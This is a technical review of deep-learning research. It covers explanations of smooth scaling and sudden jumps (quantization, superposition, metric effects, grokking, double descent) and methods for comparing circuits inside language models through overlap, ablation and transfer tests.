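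Michaud and colleagues assumed that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so n grows in proportion to N. They also assumed that a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, so rarer skills require more data. The reducible loss then falls as D^(−a/(a+1)), where D is the number of training examples. With a = 1, learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much data. The same reasoning gives the same exponent for training steps. These predictions are useful because researchers can measure the exponents separately. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also assumes discrete skills, the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

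### What the experiments found

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input named a subtask and gave 100 random bits, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The three bits differed between subtasks, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss dropped sharply above a certain network size or amount of data, roughly in order of frequency, with the most common subtasks first. The average loss over all subtasks still followed a power law. So smooth scaling can come from many jumps if the data have the right structure. But the researchers built that structure into the data, so the experiment can't show that ordinary text has it.

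On about 10 million tokens, the average loss of the six smallest of seven Pythia language models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model didn't fit the curve. With that exponent, ten times as many skills would leave 83% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss would take about 4,000 times as many skills.

On some tokens, the loss fell at one model size, as the theory predicts for a single skill. On most tokens, though, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that these tokens draw on several skills, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute from such curves, because both abrupt and gradual curves fit it. They acknowledged that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler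 explanation.

They also looked for the skills inside the smallest model. They computed the gradient for each of 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups were the skills, a log-log plot of their sizes against their ranks should have had a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is compatible with the theory, but also with any a from 0.04 to 0.44, so the test is weak. Similar gradients also don't prove that two tokens rely on the same components; showing that would take an intervention.

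*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives the hypothesis some theoretical support by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions. But in that model, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, rather than strictly one after another.

### Features that share too little space

A competing explanation for the smooth curve is based on how networks store information. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a particular word. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in vectors with at most a few thousand dimensions. It can do this through superposition, in which features share dimensions and their vectors overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

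In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in a toy network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list from them. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step. With strong weight decay, there was little superposition. In the ideal case, such a network represents the m most common features perfectly and ignores the rest, so the loss is the total frequency of the ignored features. The loss in the quantization model is the same sum, so the same frequencies give the same law, m^(−a).

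With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from interference between their vectors. When many vectors spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves the loss. This held whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line, but the loss fell faster when the distribution was very uneven (a above about 0.5).

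Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the models' output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m. After allowing for a loss that doesn't depend on model size, the remaining loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

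This match is only indirect evidence about the cause. The toy network has no transformer layers, and larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from processing in the layers to fall at a similar rate, in which case researchers can't use the exponent to separate the two contributions. Fitted exponents also depend on how much loss the analyst treats as irreducible. Their account also explains little about jumps, because under strong superposition every extra dimension slightly improves all the features. If their account is right, the smooth curve has a cause that doesn't require jumps.

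The two accounts make different predictions about several experiments:

| Experiment | Skills learned whole | Features sharing dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on data with different skill or feature frequencies | The exponent changes | The exponent stays near 1, unless the frequencies are very uneven |
| Increase superposition while keeping width and data fixed | No effect predicted | The loss falls |
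| Compare errors on common and rare items | None on common items, complete failure on rare ones | Some error on all items |
| Test one narrow skill across model sizes | An abrupt change | A gradual change |
| Add layers while keeping the width fixed | The model has room for more skills | Interference between features stays about the same |

Liu and colleagues carried out the first two in the toy network, and both predictions of the superposition account held. But they only observed the finished language models. Both accounts could be partly right, as a large model might lose some accuracy to interference between features and some to skills that its layers haven't learned.

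### Jumps produced by the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that apparent emergence comes from researchers' choice of metric, so some jumps may not need a cause inside the network. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95% as models grow, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The small models seem to lack an ability that the large ones have, although accuracy on each token improves smoothly. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that Schaeffer produced the same effect in a vision model by applying similarly harsh metrics.

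On this view, the smooth curve and the jump have the same cause only because they are two measurements of the same improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that averaging over easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold, and recommends checking whether a jump remains when the metric, the question set or the prompt changes.

Some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability a model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error. Both measures improved only after the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous breaks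 in several continuous measures.

Chance differences between training runs may also explain sudden jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared runs that differed only in their random seed. Near the size at which an ability seemed to emerge, the results formed two clusters, one of successful runs and one of failed runs, even when measured with continuous metrics. As models got larger, the probability of success could rise smoothly even though each run either succeeded or failed. A researcher who trained one model of each size would see a jump at a size that depended partly on luck.

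This complicates a test that Michaud and colleagues suggested, which was to train several models of each size and see whether their average loss on a token still drops suddenly. A smooth average doesn't rule out discrete learning, because it could come from mixing runs that have the skill with runs that lack it. The test therefore has to include how the losses of individual runs are distributed.

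A smooth loss curve can also hide jumps within a single training run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the change in loss by direction in weight space and grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. They found groups that corresponded to interpretable breakthroughs, even though the total loss was smooth. This supports the idea that a smooth curve can average over jumps, but not the further claims that skills are indivisible or that their frequencies set the exponent.

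### Grokking: gradual change beneath a jump

Grokking is a delay between memorising training examples and learning the rule behind them. The network answers all its training examples correctly early on but does badly on new ones, and its accuracy on new examples rises sharply only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small transformer during this delay.

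The task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The one-layer network trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It learned to turn each number into an angle on a circle and to add the angles using trigonometric identities. It did this at five "key frequencies", which determine how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The team confirmed this by ablation. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

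Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could measure how much of it existed earlier in training. One measure was the loss on the training examples after they removed the key frequencies from the network's output. A network that has only memorised its answers should hardly need these frequencies, so a rise in this loss indicates that it has begun to rely on the general algorithm. The other measure was the loss when they kept only the key frequencies, which falls as the algorithm improves.

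Training went through three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

1. **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network learned the training examples without using the key frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400–9,400).** The general algorithm developed gradually, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
3. **Cleanup (epochs 9,400–14,000).** Weight decay removed the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

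Most of the mechanism behind the jump had therefore formed before the jump. Switching to a continuous metric would not have revealed this, because the ordinary test loss is continuous and still fell suddenly. The researchers needed to know which internal quantity to track. A skill can form gradually inside a network and then appear abruptly in its performance, which qualifies the idea that skills are learned all at once.

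The measures work only for this task and require a fully trained network, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). With enough training data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared.

A related account describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one that achieves the same result with smaller weights, so that weight decay favours it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this account correctly predicted two new effects. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising when it trains further on too little data. The other is semi-grokking, in which a network improves late but reaches only partial accuracy. These results are better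 evidence for the account than its fit to the original curves, because they came from conditions that nobody had used to construct it.

### Are grokking and double descent the same phenomenon?

In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. The same can happen as training continues. Double descent resembles grokking because in both cases a network overfits and later improves on new data.

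Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argued in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that both phenomena come from patterns that a network learns at different speeds. The network first learns a fairly general rule of thumb, then memorises, which helps only on the training data, and finally learns a slow pattern that generalises well and that training ultimately favours. If the rule of thumb works well, test performance rises early, falls during memorisation and rises again, which is double descent. If the rule of thumb is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, test performance stays low and then jumps, which is grokking.

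In their mathematical model, each pattern follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of getting a training example right = γ / (1 + e^(−s(t − b)))

Here t is training time. For each pattern, γ is the highest accuracy it reaches, s is its learning speed and b is the time when its accuracy rises fastest. Each pattern also has a number for how well it generalises. Changing γ for the first and last patterns was enough to turn one phenomenon into the other.

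Producing both curves is a weak test, because three patterns with four adjustable numbers each can imitate many curves. Davies and colleagues also made a prediction that could have failed. If model size acts like training time, grokking should appear as model size increases, just as double descent does. They found this when they trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97. The result supports the parallel between size and time, but it doesn't show that learning speeds are the cause, because other theories that treat the two alike would predict it too.

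The effects of weight decay fit less easily with the idea of a shared cause. Earlier researchers had found that weight decay can stop networks from learning slow features in double descent, whereas it speeds up generalisation in grokking. Davies and colleagues suggested that it helps in grokking by hindering memorisation, but called this speculation.

Later papers propose different common causes. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extends the competition between memorising and general circuits to all three phenomena. It predicts double descent only when training data are scarce, and steady improvement with network size when data are plentiful. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) instead measures a network's "effective parameters", which gauge how complex its behaviour is on a given set of inputs. In both grokking and double descent, the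 later improvement on new data coincided with a growing gap between the measure's values on training and test inputs. This shared pattern doesn't establish that the two phenomena have the same cause.

Researchers haven't settled on an explanation even for grokking alone. *Omnigrok* (2022) lists proposals ranging from the slow formation of good representations to a random walk through the space of weights. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (January 2026) reports that researchers still don't fully understand how networks generalise in double descent.

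### When is a unifying theory worth having?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, invented a deliberately absurd "unified theory" to show how little a good fit can mean. They rounded the parameters of networks that showed double descent and grokking, and counted how many were prime. The count closely followed test performance in both cases. Nobody would expect to improve a network by controlling how many of its parameters are prime, even though one could make up a story about training favouring prime-valued weights.

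They distinguish narrow explanations, devised after the fact to explain one curiosity, from broad theories that improve our understanding of learning in general. In their view, grokking and double descent matter mostly as tests for broad theories, because neither appears much in practice. Grokking usually occurs in networks trained on small algorithmic tasks, and suitable regularisation tends to remove double descent. The evidence on grokking may be changing, since *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* cites a report of it in the pre-training of large language models.

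Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that researchers' estimates of which theories will prove useful are imprecise but better than chance. Judging theories by usefulness raises a harder problem here, because usefulness and truth are different standards. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that two equally accurate explanations can differ in value, so a narrow explanation might still identify the real cause. The prime-number theory fails as a causal account because there is no reason to think that changing the number of primes would change how well the network generalises.

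Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about broad theories. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that one, which they call "learning mechanics", is already emerging. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical regularities such as scaling laws, and behaviours that recur across very different systems. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training and makes numerical predictions that experiments could refute. It would mostly describe aggregate quantities, as physics describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and leave the study of individual circuits to mechanistic interpretability.

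Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to fail in many small, hand-built cases, and accept these failures in order to get a simple account of realistic networks. Grokking on modular addition and the parity experiment may well be such cases. A theory of average loss could therefore be correct and still not explain why a particular ability appears suddenly.

Even accurate prediction isn't enough to show a shared cause. Biderman and colleagues point out that one can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what produces it. The better test, as with induction heads, is to change the proposed cause and see whether the sudden jump and the smooth improvement both respond as the theory predicts.

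The quantization model allows such an experiment. If text that requires one skill becomes more common in the training data, that skill should appear in smaller models. If the frequencies of all the skills change, the exponent of the average loss should change by a predictable amount. Michaud and colleagues found both patterns in their artificial data, but nobody has yet shown both together in a language model. If the skill appeared in smaller models but the exponent stayed the same, the jumps would depend on how often models need each skill, and the smooth curve would need another explanation, such as superposition.

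## If two tasks use the same components, do they share a mechanism?

The most direct way to compare two behaviours in one network is to count the components their circuits share. But unrelated tasks may also use the same general-purpose components, so the count means little until we know how much overlap to expect between unrelated tasks.

### How researchers find circuits automatically

Patching every component separately takes one run of the model per component for each prompt. A model with a few billion parameters has hundreds of attention heads and MLP blocks, and hundreds of thousands of neurons inside those blocks, so researchers usually estimate the effects instead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the standard calculation, attribution patching. It starts from a clean prompt, such as "47 + 63 =", and a corrupted prompt with a different answer:

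estimated effect = (activation on corrupted prompt − activation on clean prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes as the component's activation changes. Suppose an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2, so patching this component should lower the log-probability by about 1.2. Real activations are vectors, so the calculation multiplies the change in each entry by that entry's gradient and adds up the results. This method can score every component at once, because a single backward pass (the step that computes gradients in training) gives all the gradients.

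This estimate misses an important component when the log-probability is flat near the clean activation but falls steeply further on, because the gradient at the clean activation is then close to zero. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is a common refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring components, for instance the top 10%.

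### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that are in at least one of them. It is 0 if the circuits share no components and 1 if they are identical. Suppose a network has 1,000 components and we choose two circuits of 100 components at random. Each component of the first circuit has a one-in-ten chance of being in the second, so we expect them to share about 10. That leaves 190 components in at least one circuit, and an index of 10/190, or about 0.05. If two random circuits each contain a proportion p of the network, the expected index is about p / (2 − p).

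This baseline is too low if the discovery method favours one type of component. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG to it, a typical circuit of 24 components had about 22 MLP blocks and 2 heads. Two such circuits must share at least 18 of the 26 blocks, so their index is at least 18/30, or 0.60. Choosing 22 blocks and 2 heads at random gives about 0.63, twelve times the simple baseline. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, the same calculation gives only about 0.15.

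### One circuit for names and colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argued that two tasks with little in common on the surface use mostly the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium. One was indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. The other was Colored Objects, in which the model reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then has to name the colour of one of them. Each Colored Objects prompt began with a solved example.

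The team used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those, and so on back through the network. The two circuits had similar steps:

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice | Heads of the same kinds detect that "pencil" is in both the list and the question |
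| Pass on the result | Inhibition heads send a signal against "John" | Content-gatherer heads send a signal in favour of the pencil |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it | Mover heads attend to the pencil's colour and copy it |
| Suppress a wrong answer | A negative mover head makes "John" less likely | The same head has almost no effect |

Blocking the content-gatherer heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy from about 50% to 35%, roughly what guessing among the three colours would give. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

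Using the top 2% of heads at each step, Merullo and colleagues found 25 heads that both circuits used. Four more belonged only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit, so the overlap (Jaccard index) was 25/32, or 0.78. Random circuits of these sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads, giving an index of about 0.04. A preference for MLP blocks can't have inflated the overlap, because the comparison covered only heads. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show whether the tasks share MLP blocks.

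Two other tasks provided a more realistic baseline. One was to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Its circuit had 18 components, four of which were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. The other task was to name a country's capital. Its circuit had 16 components, and four of them, all mover heads, were also in both the colour and name circuits. Unrelated tasks therefore shared some components, but far fewer than the name and colour tasks did.

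### Making one circuit behave like the other

GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour questions with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads from the name task were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. If these heads could work as they do in the name task, forcing them to attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads ignore those colours.

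The team therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

The higher accuracy is not strong evidence by itself, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head also makes whatever it attends to less likely, so pointing it at wrong answers should help on many tasks. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. Once the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended to those colours 8.7% less on average and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer. The researchers had predicted both changes from the name circuit.

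This result supports a shared mechanism for part of the process. The mover heads respond to inhibition in the same way in both tasks, although the unmodified model doesn't use inhibition well when it answers colour questions. Without any intervention, the two circuits share the steps that detect a repetition and copy an answer.

The overlap was smaller in larger models. In a preliminary comparison of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But many of the heads used for one task in GPT-2 XL did the same job as heads used for the other, so similar processing doesn't require the same heads.

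### When unrelated tasks have similar circuits

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of overlap did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is the difference between networks 1 and 2 in the invented example above. They compared six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

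For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of its prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so the control was to remove the same number of heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random from outside the circuit. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing the circuit took away 56% more of the model's original accuracy than removing the control set, on average over models and tasks. The control set can't always be as large as the circuit. If a circuit contains 22 of a model's 26 MLP blocks, only four are left for the control, so the comparison may exaggerate how important the circuit is.

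To test whether a circuit mattered especially for its own task, they calculated a specificity gap:

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

Here Δ(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, when the researchers remove task B's circuit. If removing addition's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 40 on average, addition's gap is 20. A gap near zero means that the other tasks' circuits matter about as much for addition, on average, as its own does.

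They did this for circuits made of whole components and for circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They also used a second method for finding circuits, relevance patching (RelP), which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network. The last column gives the circuits' consistency, which is the median proportion of a single prompt's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit.

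| Parts of the circuit | Discovery method | Average specificity gap | Consistency across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

For whole components found with EAP-IG, another task's circuit was almost as important to a task as its own. The gap between the two circuits was 1.6 points when activations were replaced with their averages instead of zero, so the result doesn't depend on the type of ablation.

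The circuits may be unspecific partly because they are large. A model without most of its MLP blocks could hardly do any task, whichever circuit the researchers meant to remove. But most circuits were still unspecific when Li and Subramani selected only the top 5% of components. At 1%, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

### Why the circuits overlap

The component circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 with EAP-IG. In the two Gemma models, the index for pairs of tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, so the lowest values were no higher than chance if we allow for component type. In Llama-3.2-3B, two circuits shared on average at least a third of the components in either, more than twice the corresponding baseline of 0.15. Even there, the overlap can't mean the tasks share a mechanism in any useful sense, because they include addition and science questions.

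All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text token. Another attended to the digits in addition problems and to the names in indirect object identification, which suggests that it gathers whatever information the current task requires. That would make it a general-purpose component, but the researchers examined only where it attends, not what it contributes.

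A component can also appear in two circuits but do something different in each. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and represents many features, so two tasks may rely on different features in the same block.

Measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from different tasks. Overlap between two circuits can therefore reflect the kind of component that the method tends to select. Researchers should compare circuits found with the same method and check whether another method gives the same pattern.

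Circuits made up of individual neurons hardly overlapped between tasks, except those for the two sets of science questions. But most of the neurons that mattered on one prompt did not recur across the task, so the task's circuit left out much of what the model used on any particular prompt.

Two circuits built from components that recur across prompts could overlap merely because the tasks have similarly worded prompts. In indirect object identification, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing the most important features for each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by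 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

These findings weaken any argument based on overlap alone, but they don't refute Merullo and colleagues' conclusion. The name and colour circuits overlapped much more than the circuits for other tasks did, the shared heads had similar roles, and an intervention based on one circuit had the predicted effect in the other task.

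### Overlap that follows the ability

Comparison tasks can show whether circuits overlap because the tasks require the same ability or because the prompts are worded similarly. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied ability and wording separately in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts asked the model to calculate "2 * 1 + 3", and others asked it to calculate the same expression written in words. A third kind gave the expression in numerals but asked the model to write it out in words instead of calculating it. Other tasks tested grammar and word meaning.

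The study compared the edges between components instead of the components themselves, so two circuits with the same MLP blocks could still differ if those blocks were connected differently. The circuits for calculation were similar for numerals and words, but spelling out the same expression used a different circuit. Circuits for arithmetic and for language were largely separate, even when both tasks involved working out how parts of an expression or sentence fit together. Overlap therefore depended more on the ability a task required than on its vocabulary. One weakness is that the main experiments scored only the first token of each answer, which makes spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" little more than naming the first number.

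Kisako and colleagues also tested whether the circuit for one task could support another. They ran the model on task A but kept only the edges in task B's circuit intact, and replaced what passed along all other edges with activations from a corrupted prompt for task A. The proportion of performance that remained is the cross-task faithfulness:

F(A, B) = (score with B's circuit intact − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

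A value of 1 means that B's circuit fully preserves performance on A, and 0 means that it preserves none. If the clean and corrupted scores are close, a small change in score can produce a large value, so the researchers recommend also checking the unscaled scores. This test also indicated that the arithmetic and linguistic circuits were largely separate. It can reveal sharing even when the Jaccard index is low. But it transfers only a list of edges, so it doesn't show that the edges carry the same information in both tasks.

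Random sets of components from the same layers can also serve as a baseline. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*) chose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M that affected how the model responded to different numbers of two symbols. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, each saying in effect that something was open or closed, and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads therefore matter for both tasks. But Li and colleagues had chosen them using prompts with yes-or-no answers, which the second task also had, so this comparison doesn't establish whether the heads weigh evidence or help to choose between "yes" and "no".

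How overlap changes with circuit size is also informative. For random circuits, the index rises steadily as the circuits grow and reaches 1 when both contain the whole network. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found no such steady rise for the neurons that models use for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The paper interprets this as a sign that all three formats share a small core of neurons, and that neurons specific to one format rank lower.

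### Using overlap to predict success

If two tasks depend on the same mechanism, how much a model uses the first task's circuit should help predict whether it succeeds at the second. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested this in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, 2026). The models added and subtracted two- or three-digit numbers, written in numerals or in English, Spanish or Italian words.

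For each format, the team took the top 1% of MLP neurons by attribution score. Researchers usually use attribution patching to find the components that favour the right answer, but these models often got the verbal problems wrong, so the team looked for neurons that contributed to whatever answer the model gave. They compared the model's answer to a problem such as "44 + 22" with its answer after they replaced plus with minus, or minus with plus.

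| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

These indices are higher than the 0.005 expected for random circuits of this size. An index of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other.

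Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but with only 13 models the Italian result was not statistically significant. Some other difference between the models, such as their size or training data, could have increased both overlap and accuracy.

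Comparing problems within one model avoids that objection. For each verbal problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit to measure how strongly the model used the circuit. The total was significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and nine in Italian. They also measured the circuit's causal contribution directly by patching activations, and found that it predicted success too. A problem's difficulty could still affect both how strongly the model uses the circuit and whether it answers correctly.

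A model's use of its numeric circuit on verbal problems predicted failure better than success. When the model hardly used the circuit, it almost always got the answer wrong, but when it used the circuit strongly, it still often failed. We would expect this if the shared neurons were necessary for the calculation but not enough for a correct answer.

A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness as well as use of the numeric circuit did, or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, compared with 11.0% for circuit use. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Adding circuit use to uncertainty still improved the prediction in all three languages.

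De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap predicts success, and that their method can't reveal what the shared neurons compute. The same neurons could in principle take part in different calculations for numerals and for words.

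## If two circuits look different, are the mechanisms different?

Little overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms are separate. A network can contain several routes to the same result, and a search that keeps as few connections as possible may find one route for some prompts and another for others. A transfer test is more direct. Researchers find a circuit using one kind of prompt and measure how well it works on another kind.

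### How a transfer test works

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score the faithfulness of a circuit C on the same scale as Kisako and colleagues, from 0 for a fully corrupted run to 1 for the full model:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the margin between the right answer and a wrong one, in logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). G is the full model, and ∅ is the model when every edge carries activations from a corrupted prompt. If the margin is 5 for the full model, −1 for the fully corrupted one and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4.8/6, or 0.8. The score can exceed 1, if the circuit has a larger margin than the full model, or fall below 0.

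To test transfer from condition i to condition j, the researchers run both conditions' circuits on the same new prompts from j:

shortfall(i → j) = f(circuit found on j) − f(circuit found on i)

Rai and colleagues compare with j's own circuit because some circuits aren't very faithful even on the kind of prompt used to find them. Small shortfalls can also arise from the choice of test prompts. To estimate this noise, they drew two random samples (with replacement) from a condition's 200 test prompts, scored the condition's own circuit on each, and recorded the difference between the two scores. They repeated this 2,000 times. The noise threshold is the value that only 5% of these differences exceeded, typically about 0.06. A transfer fails if its shortfall is larger than the thresholds of both conditions.

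If transfer succeeds in both directions, either circuit can replace the other, however different they look. Failure in both directions is the best evidence for different mechanisms, because it means that neither circuit contains everything needed for the other condition. Success in only one direction is harder to interpret.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

In the copying experiment mentioned earlier, Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words in a prompt were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, so the model had to continue with the target. The team sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and drew all the words in a prompt from one band. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion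 to frequency.

They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests one edge at a time and removes it if feeding it a corrupted activation barely changes the output. They ran it three times, with fresh prompts each time, for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The table compares the circuits' overlap (the Jaccard index of their edges) with their accuracy.

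| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped reliably less than circuits from the same band, so word frequency affected which edges ACDC kept. But most of the variation had nothing to do with frequency. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet each of those circuits was 99–102% as accurate on the others' prompts as on its own prompts.

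The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to do the task. In the largest model they gave only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundant routes in the model could explain this pattern. Each run of ACDC would keep some of them, so few edges would appear in every circuit, but the edges in most circuits would together be enough for the computation.

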